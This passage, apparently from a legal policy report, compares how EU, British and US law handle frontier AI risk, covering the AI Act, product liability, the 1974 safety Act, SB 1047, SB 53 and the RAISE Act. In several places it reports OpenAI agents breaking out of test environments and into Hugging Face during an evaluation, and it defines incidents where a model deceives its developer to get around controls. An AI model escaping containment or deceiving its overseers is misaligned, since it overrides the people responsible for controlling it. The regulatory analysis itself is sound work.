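The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

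Losing access to the European market could cost such a company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the software company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He told Help Net Security for *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that an order to stop using a system until someone can prove compliance may hurt more than a fine.

The Commission made its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48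 says these companies were asked about safety, but Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably right. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, confirms that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission's tone sharpened after AI agents broke out of their test environments. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). By early December 2026 no fine or recall under these powers had been reported, and a request for information does not establish that a company broke the law.

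The AI Office will need its own experts to challenge a company's criteria. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also recommended recruiting as Britain's AI Security Institute does, with higher pay and faster hiring.

The Commission's authority over unreleased models is uncertain. The AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market and largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches that market. The Code does ask signatories to manage risk during development, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, and a company could argue that such a test falls outside the Act until it sells the model in Europe.

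### Who has to prove what in Europe

The burden of proof in the EU depends on what the Commission wants to do:

| Decision | Who has to make the case | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | The company, to itself | The risks are acceptable under its own criteria |
| Demonstrating compliance | The company, when the Commission asks | It follows the Code, or has an adequate alternative |
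| Ordering safeguards | The Commission | An evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
| Imposing a fine | The Commission | The company broke its duties intentionally or negligently |

A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has to demonstrate another adequate way of complying and can't wait for the Commission to find fault. Signatories start with an easier task, because the Commission concentrates on checking whether they keep to the Code.

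The Commission bears a heavier burden of proof when it wants to punish a company. In European competition cases, it has to prove the infringement, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. If the EU courts took the same approach to the AI Act, an inconclusive test would favour the company. The Commission would find it easier to prove a procedural failure, such as a missing assessment or misleading information, than to prove that a company's carefully justified criteria tolerated too much risk.

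Much of the evidence will also come from the companies. Under Article 55 they must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points to legal uncertainty about which incidents count. The Code sets deadlines for the first report, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Help Net Security, members of the public can't use the Commission's complaints tool for suspected breaches of Article 55. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain through a separate channel, and insiders can report anonymously.

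### Claims by injured people

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation, which the AI Act does not. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that companies put on the market after that date, and it expressly includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not negligent.

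The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. For a complex AI model that could be close to impossible, so the Directive makes it easier in several ways:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. A company that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
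- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a hospital's AI software recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and injures a patient. The company would have to show that the product was not defective or that something else caused the injury, and the patient would not have to explain how the model reached its answer.

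The Directive will probably do less about catastrophic misuse. It does not let a company escape liability just because a criminal also contributed to the harm. But victims of an engineered pandemic would have to find out which model the attacker had used and persuade a court that it was defective. A breach of Article 55 might help them if the court accepted that the article is the right kind of safety rule, which is untested.

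A developer could also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although national governments may remove this defence. Using it would be awkward for a frontier developer, which would have to prove that even the most advanced testing could not have found the danger.

### Whether Britain's 1974 Act already applies

Neither EU law applies in Great Britain, but the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, which contains the reasonably practicable test, might already cover a frontier developer. Section 3 requires employers to conduct their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people outside their workforce to risks to their health or safety.

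The duty also applies outside factories. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under section 3 over the operation in which officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent man they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. A company whose London staff train or test AI models is also an employer conducting a business. If its work exposed the public to a real risk of injury, the wording of section 3 would seem to apply.

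HSE describes the duty holder as the person or organisation that creates the risk, which would also fit a developer. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE’s regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates HSE's statement on AI to January 2026. The statement places AI within existing health and safety law, but the remit it sets out for HSE is mainly about workplaces, covering AI that affects safety at work and AI in machinery and other workplace products. The remit also includes AI that affects HSE's role in protecting "people and places", a phrase broad enough to include the public. HSE does not claim in the statement to regulate the training of frontier models.

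Section 6 of the Act is narrower but less uncertain. It covers anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies articles for use at work. In a parliamentary answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the government said that these articles include AI software, and that suppliers must develop tests "sufficient to demonstrate that their product is safe". Because the duty concerns safety in use at work, it would fit a model that controls a factory robot better than one that a terrorist uses at home.

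No reported prosecution has tested whether section 3 reaches a frontier developer, and a prosecutor would face several difficulties:

- Section 3 covers only health and safety. A break-in that exposed a company's files would not count, though one that disabled a hospital might.
- The Act applies in Great Britain, while the largest American developers probably do most of their training elsewhere. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, is the most obvious company for a test case.
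- For misuse, the prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the developer's business created the risk, even though a criminal would have to act before anyone was hurt.
- The prosecutor's task would be harder still if nobody had been hurt yet.

If a prosecutor overcame these difficulties, section 40 would shift the burden of proof to the developer. HSE inspectors can also issue a prohibition notice, which stops an activity that they believe involves a risk of serious personal injury. In theory an inspector could halt a dangerous training run at a British laboratory without waiting for a trial, but HSE would need outside expertise to justify the notice, probably from the AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no regulatory powers.

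Section 3 therefore gives Britain a legal argument against a reckless developer, but hardly a system of regulation. HSE could make the argument clearer without new legislation by publishing its view of what section 3 requires of a frontier developer. HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how health and safety law applies to AI, though it has not promised to address this question.

### The missing British AI bill

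In 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* later described the government as drafting a bill on the public safety risks of frontier AI. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced one.

Some parliamentarians want stricter AI law. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised existing protections. The committee wants an AI Act and a statutory body that could test systems before sale and withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*. In the same month more than 70 MPs and peers supported a proposal by Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, to ban superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach, as reported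 by Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you can’t adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This could serve as a risk acceptance criterion stated in words, but it was only a request. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that his announcement placed no obligation on AI developers (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

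The government has instead tried to add AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It tabled an amendment on 19 October and plans to fill in details through secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Miller's *Cyber security* describes a more modest power to gather information when someone's loss of control over an AI agent causes an incident, and reports that a minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover. Neither Smith nor Miller describes a limit on how much risk a developer may take.

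On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027 (WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and called for independent experts to check that developers are managing the risks (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing.

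The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) has a more detailed plan for domestic law. The committee of MPs found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety, and listed the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk first among ten gaps. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session that would give developers a statutory duty to prevent harm.

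Under the committee's plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules. The regulator could pause dangerous training, block a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence.

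This would correct the main weakness of the European scheme, which is that each company writes its own criteria and the Commission has to challenge them afterwards. It would also be closer to existing British safety law. Ministers would still have to decide whether to set the limits for AI in numbers or words, and whether a developer could defend itself by proving that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable.

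## What American law requires

Two state legislatures have passed bills that would have made it illegal to release a frontier model posing an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed the first in 2024. New York's governor signed the second in 2025, but only after legislators agreed to remove that rule. The state laws that were enacted mostly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

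### Reasonable care in California's SB 1047

California's bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's compute threshold. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required developers to "take reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model, or deploying it internally, if "there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable such harm.

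Unlike the duty of care, which concerned the developer's conduct, the bar on release concerned the model itself. A developer that had taken every reasonable precaution could still have broken the law by releasing a model that remained too dangerous. In this respect the bar resembled the upper limits in British safety regulation, except that a court would probably have weighed the model's benefits when deciding which risks were unreasonable.

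SB 1047 listed four factors for judges to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a developer couldn't escape liability just by matching its rivals. From 2027 a state agency would also have issued yearly guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, subject to approval by a new nine-member board. This guidance could have developed into something like HSE's good practice.

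A senior officer of the company would have had to sign a yearly statement assessing the risk that its protocol was not enough. The officer could hardly have done this without considering dangers the protocol might have missed. Collman and colleagues found that the voluntary frameworks neglected such dangers.

Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have had to sue and prove the violation, whereas Britain reverses the burden of proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* stresses that reasonable care is the ordinary common-law standard, and that developers would not have had to prove their models safe or prevent every harm. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, but only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximum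 would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

### The objections and the veto

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Anthropic objected to an earlier version because it let officials enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. Legislators then narrowed those powers and required "reasonable care" instead of "reasonable assurance", and Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

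Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its scope. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing.

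In his veto message, Newsom did not call "reasonable care" or "unreasonable risk" vague. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols should be mandatory. His complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions is only partly fair. A harmless model would have passed the risk test easily, though its developer would still have had to pay for the protocol, the tests and a yearly audit.

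### New York's bar on release

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The Act defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of weapon or autonomous conduct.

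Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) discusses the bar under the heading "Strict Liability". The heading partly fits because the bar did not mention care, so a careful developer could still have broken it. But strict liability normally requires automatic compensation for victims, which the bar would not have required. The attorney general would have enforced it by seeking penalties.

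Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* complained that the attorney general would have "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. According to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, the AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that developers can't foresee every harmful use of their products and predicted that companies would withhold advanced models from New York.

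### Why New York dropped it

In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with text nearly identical to SB 53, a lighter law that Newsom had signed that September, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). SB 53 has no bar on release, so the replacement dropped New York's. Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, pointed out that under the new text a developer could release a model that had failed its own safety tests.

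Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December, on condition that legislators amend it. Her signing memo is the best evidence that vagueness was the reason. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the memo as saying that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". But this complaint was about the bill generally, and the changes she then described concerned publishing frameworks and reporting incidents, not the definition of unreasonable risk.

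Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, confirmed to the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on following California, and that the bill's supporters had failed to change its mind. He also described heavy pressure from venture capitalists during the negotiations.

Industry wanted the two states' laws to match. Lobbyists argued that uniform laws would give companies certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". A political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president had run advertisements against the bill's other sponsor, Alex Bores. Hochul's spokesperson denied that campaign donations affected her decisions.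 Lobbying may not explain every change, since Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked.

The evidence therefore suggests that the bar was removed mainly because the governor wanted California's law, under pressure from companies that also wanted it. Concern about vagueness may have contributed, but legislators could have addressed this by adding a list of considerations like SB 1047's or asking a regulator for guidance. The sponsors won some concessions, including a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, as City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) recounts.

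The amendment passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its opening findings still say that safety will partly depend on developers "taking due care", but the operative sections impose no general duty to take it.

### The company writes the rule

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the amended RAISE Act and SB 53 require identical frameworks and use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

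| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the developer | Reasonable care | A safety protocol with reasonable protections | Follow its own published framework |
| Bar on release | If there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | If release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million in California; $1 million, then $3 million in New York |

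Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a framework. The amended bill, as published by the New York State Senate, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. When it decides to deploy a model, the company must also review whether its safeguards are adequate.

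Neither law specifies what "adequate" means. If a framework requires a certain test before release and the company skips it, the attorney general can sue. But if the framework allows release whenever managers judge the risk "manageable", the attorney general would have to show that they never made that judgement or misrepresented it. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

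This gives companies a reason to be vague. If a developer promises to pause when a filter misses more than 1% of dangerous requests, officials can enforce that promise, but they can enforce little against a developer that only promises to "consider" pausing. Companies can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Breaking a promise in that policy would therefore not necessarily break California law.

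The laws prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. They exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company's private estimate of the risk were far higher than the one it published, officials could act without first deciding how much risk was acceptable.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's legislature cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, or 0.015% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The EU could fine the same company 3% of its revenue, 200 times as much.

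New York's Department of Financial Services will have a new office to oversee developers, with broad rulemaking power that California's agency lacks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The office could require companies to state their acceptance criteria more precisely. But a rule against releasing dangerous models would be easier to challenge in court, because legislators have just deleted one.

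### What the figure of 50 people means

Both laws use numbers to define catastrophic risk, but neither number limits how much risk is acceptable. The laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

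The figures describe how bad an event must be before the law covers it, but they don't set an acceptable probability. HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people includes a frequency, whereas the American definition addresses likelihood only with the words "foreseeable and material". That wording doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance of 10,000 deaths is material, or what a developer must do if it is.

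This definition is in some ways broader than the one New York dropped. It sets a lower threshold for the number of victims, and it no longer requires the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York's law therefore now covers more kinds of catastrophe, though it requires developers to do less to prevent them.

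The definition also limits the marginal-risk argument that a model adds little risk when its information is already public. It excludes harm from information that is public in similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that frontier developers build. A developer can therefore point to a textbook that explains how to grow a pathogen, but not to a competitor's chatbot that does the same.

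The reporting requirements are narrower. The theft of a model's weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. An incident can count before anyone is hurt if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so whether it qualified would depend mostly on whether OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI. Developers must report a qualifying incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

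### Auditors, assessors and the White House accord

An outside auditor could at least check whether a company follows its framework, and could find, for example, that it skipped a test it had promised to run. SB 1047 required yearly audits, and so did the RAISE Act as first introduced. New York's legislators removed the RAISE Act's audits in an amendment that preceded the 2026 one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley lists audits among the things the 2026 amendment removed, perhaps because it compared an earlier draft. SB 315 in Illinois relies on audits to strengthen this kind of law. But unless an auditor also has a standard to apply, it can't fail a company for writing a lax framework.

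SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have gone further by letting outsiders write standards. Under an early version, the state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have had a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. The assessors would in effect have decided what reasonable care required, as HSE does when it recognises good practice. But HSE doesn't compete with other regulators for business. If developers could choose their assessor, they would have a reason to choose a lenient one, and a victim might then lose a case because of a certificate the developer had paid for.

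The companies' newest federal commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reports, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might still be sued for deceiving customers or investors.

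### Whether federal law will displace state law

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impeded a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the government could argue that state rules interfere with interstate commerce, or that compulsory disclosures violate companies' freedom of speech.

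An executive order can't repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In March 2026 it asked Congress to override state laws, including those on AI development. That spring, the law firm Cooley advised developers that the California and New York laws remained in force until Congress or a court acted. In October, WXXI News reported that New York's law was still due to take effect in January.

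Congress could copy SB 53, strengthen it or replace it with something weaker. *The Frontier Act*, a federal bill from the Office of Representative Trahan, borrows many of SB 53's definitions but treats the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law should include the requirements New York dropped, which were that developers use reasonable safeguards and not release models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Without these requirements, officials would have little recourse against a company that published everything but failed to protect people.

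SB 53 sets no limit on risk, so if a federal law overrode it, the public would mainly lose information. The greater danger is that a broad federal law might also block injury claims, which depend mostly on state law.

### Reasonable care after the harm

Negligence law already requires frontier developers to take reasonable care, even without an AI statute. The amended RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves developers' other legal duties in place. Negligence law differs from SB 1047 mainly in that a claim normally comes after someone has been hurt, and the victim must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the harm.

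The most relevant recent decision on duty of care is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its characters and killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, including negligence. The judge accepted that a company can owe a duty to the people it endangers when it releases a product that creates a foreseeable risk of harm. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

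The court decided only whether the claims could go ahead if the mother's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Her son was also a user of the app, whereas most victims of an engineered pandemic would be strangers to the developer. States differ over duties to strangers. New York's highest court, for example, held in 2001 that gun manufacturers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained handguns a duty of care in how they marketed their guns.

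*Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided the same month, shows how hard breach can be to prove. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, which required him to show at least negligence. He argued that a prudent company would not have released a system it knew could make up such claims.

The judge rejected this argument because it would have made OpenAI liable however careful it was. Walters had not identified a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken and OpenAI had not. OpenAI had evidence that it led the industry in reducing errors and had warned users about them. The case concerned one false statement, but a court that reasoned the same way about a catastrophe would ask which safeguard was missing, not whether the company should have released the model at all. In Britain,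 the company would have to show that it could not reasonably have done more.

A victim can force the developer to hand over documents, which may show that managers refused a cheap safeguard their engineers had recommended. The Hand formula would then favour the victim, and under *The T.J. Hooper* the developer couldn't rely on its rivals' failure to adopt the safeguard. A breach of the developer's own framework would also be useful evidence, though American courts don't usually treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard of care.

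### Proving that the model made the difference

Causation may be the hardest element for a victim of misuse. The victim normally has to show that, more likely than not, the harm would not have happened without the developer's negligence. In the made-up laboratory trial described earlier, 18 of 100 novices succeeded with the model and 12 of 100 succeeded without it. If the model never made anyone fail, about 12 of the 18 would have succeeded anyway. For an attacker who resembled these novices, the chance that the model made the difference would be:

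(18 − 12) ÷ 18 ≈ 33%

The victim would lose on these figures alone, even though the model raised the success rate by half. The chance that the model caused the harm exceeds 50% only if the model more than doubles the success rate. With 22 successes, the limit in that example, the chance would be about 45%. A model could therefore be slightly over the limit, and so too dangerous to release, yet leave each victim unable to prove causation from the statistics.

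Records of the attacker's conversations could change this by showing that the model solved a problem the attacker had been stuck on for months. But the developer could reply that a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

The developer would also blame the attacker. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the manufacturer of the fertiliser in the bomb, arguing that it could have made the fertiliser harder to detonate. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998 because it considered the bombers' crime the legal cause of the deaths. But in 2003 a federal judge in New York let victims of the September 11 attacks pursue claims against airlines and Boeing. He thought a jury could find hijacking foreseeable, since airport screening and secure cockpit doors exist partly to prevent it.

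A frontier developer resembles the airlines more than the fertiliser company. Its own framework lists biological attack as a danger, and its filters exist to stop attackers, so it could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. A developer that had never investigated the danger would have left less evidence against itself. Negligence law partly corrects for this by judging a developer by what a prudent company would have known. SB 1047 would have addressed the problem more directly by requiring every covered developer to assess the danger before release and keep the results.

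## Whether such standards are too vague or usefully flexible

Much of the dispute over whether standards without numerical targets are too vague is about who should work out what a law requires, and when. In a negligence case, a developer may learn exactly what reasonable care required only when a court decides, after someone has been hurt. Critics think this is far too late, because until then words like "reasonable" and "acceptable" give companies too little to follow and officials too little to enforce. Defenders reply that nobody knows enough about frontier AI to write anything more precise.

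### Who pays to work out the answer

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the choice between rules and standards as a question of cost. A rule settles in advance what people may do, for example by banning driving above 55 miles per hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves part of that decision to whoever later judges the driver's conduct. Rules cost more to create because lawmakers have to find the right speed first, while standards cost more to use because drivers have to predict what a court would decide and the court then has to work it out.

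Whether a precise rule or a flexible standard takes less effort depends largely on how often the question comes up. Millions of people drive every day, so it makes sense to study speed once and set a numerical limit. If a situation is rare and varied, lawmakers writing precise rules for it would spend most of their effort on questions that never come up.

Frontier AI falls between these cases. Suppose a regulator would have to spend £20 million to write a rule on how companies should test for one dangerous ability, while under a standard each company would spend £3 million working it out for itself. The standard would be cheaper with 5 companies, at £15 million in total, but more expensive with 15, at £45 million. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice expected between 5 and 15 companies to fall under its safety chapter, so on these invented figures either approach could be cheaper.

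Waiting to write a rule also wastes less effort when knowledge is improving quickly, since a rule written today may need replacing before many companies have used it. A standard can also become more specific over time. Kaplow notes that a court's decision can serve as a precedent, which turns part of a standard into something closer to a rule. A regulator can do the same by publishing the first good answer it receives.

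The meaning of such a standard may become clear only after an accident, as it did in *Edwards*. A standard for preventing pandemics can't develop that way, so a regulator would have to establish what it requires by reviewing developers' plans before anything went wrong.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires. Frontier developers can afford excellent lawyers, but no lawyer can tell a company how reliable its filter must be if no court or regulator has considered the question.

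### Why Britain moved away from detailed rules

By 1970 Britain had relied on detailed rules for workplace safety for more than a century. A committee chaired by Lord Robens reviewed the results in *Safety and Health at Work* (1972). It found nine main groups of statutes, supported by nearly 500 sets of subordinate regulations. Some dealt with making felt hats or cutting files by hand, and one set covered an obsolete way of making lead compounds. Yet about 8 million workers had no statutory protection, according to *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015).

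The law was detailed but unclear. The Robens committee reported that even inspectors had difficulty finding their way through it. Factory inspectors had also watched 140 construction sites for six months, and they attributed only 50 of the 270 reportable accidents to clear breaches of regulations. They thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

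The committee recommended a single Act that would begin with general duties, and Parliament largely followed this plan in 1974. Some people had told the committee that general duties would be too vague to be useful. The committee replied that these duties would apply even where no specific regulation did, and would give inspectors a reason to look at a whole workplace instead of a list of details.

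It took the objection about uncertainty seriously, though. It proposed stating the objective in the law and putting the methods in documents that officials could revise easily. Under the Alkali Act, for example, factories had to use "the best practicable means" to prevent offensive fumes, and the chief inspector published standards that factories could presume were good enough. The Asbestos Regulations of 1969 similarly prohibited dangerous exposure to dust, while a note from the inspectors supplied the figures.

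The asbestos example is less reassuring than the committee knew. The inspectors' figure for the most common type of asbestos was 2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, 20 times today's British limit of 0.1. Officials could tighten the figure without rewriting the duty, as the committee wanted. But until they did, employers could treat a dangerous exposure as compliant, much as they could under the 1972 noise code.

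Critics have said the committee trusted employers too much. Sirrs reports that the legal scholar Robert Baldwin called its picture of rules and enforcement "almost a starry-eyed one", and that Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued that a self-regulating system collapses if budget cuts stop the regulator from enforcing the law. *The Escalating Crisis of Health and Safety Law Enforcement in Great Britain* (2022) criticises self-regulation more harshly, describing it as a way of leaving employees to absorb the risks of their work.

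Deaths of employees at work have fallen by more than four-fifths since 1974, but the new law is not the only cause. Mining and heavy industry shrank over the same period. The death rate in factories had also fallen under the old rules, from 17.5 per 100,000 workers a year in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in the 1960s.

Part of the committee's reasoning doesn't apply to frontier AI. It favoured self-regulation partly because inspectors could never visit hundreds of thousands of workplaces often enough, but a regulator could know every frontier developer well. The construction survey also concerned falls, tools and lifting. For dangerous substances, the committee wanted powers to require licences. It warned that assuming "the improbable will not happen" just because control technology had improved would be irresponsible.

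### What a number would add

Some researchers think frontier AI needs numerical thresholds because verbal standards leave companies too much discretion. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set out this case in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company that sets a number in advance can't look at its risk estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along. Numbers also let companies compare dangers. Without them, a company might unknowingly set capability thresholds that tolerate 100 times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons.

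A numerical limit on risk can also be flexible, because it leaves the company free to choose its safeguards and to invent cheaper ones. In that respect it resembles a general duty more than a detailed rule.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company could use such a limit. The company first sets a tolerance for the total risk. It then models how an attack would unfold, and chooses one measure of how dangerous the AI model is and another of how well the safeguards work. Once it knows how dangerous the model is, it can calculate how good the safeguards must be to keep the risk within its tolerance.

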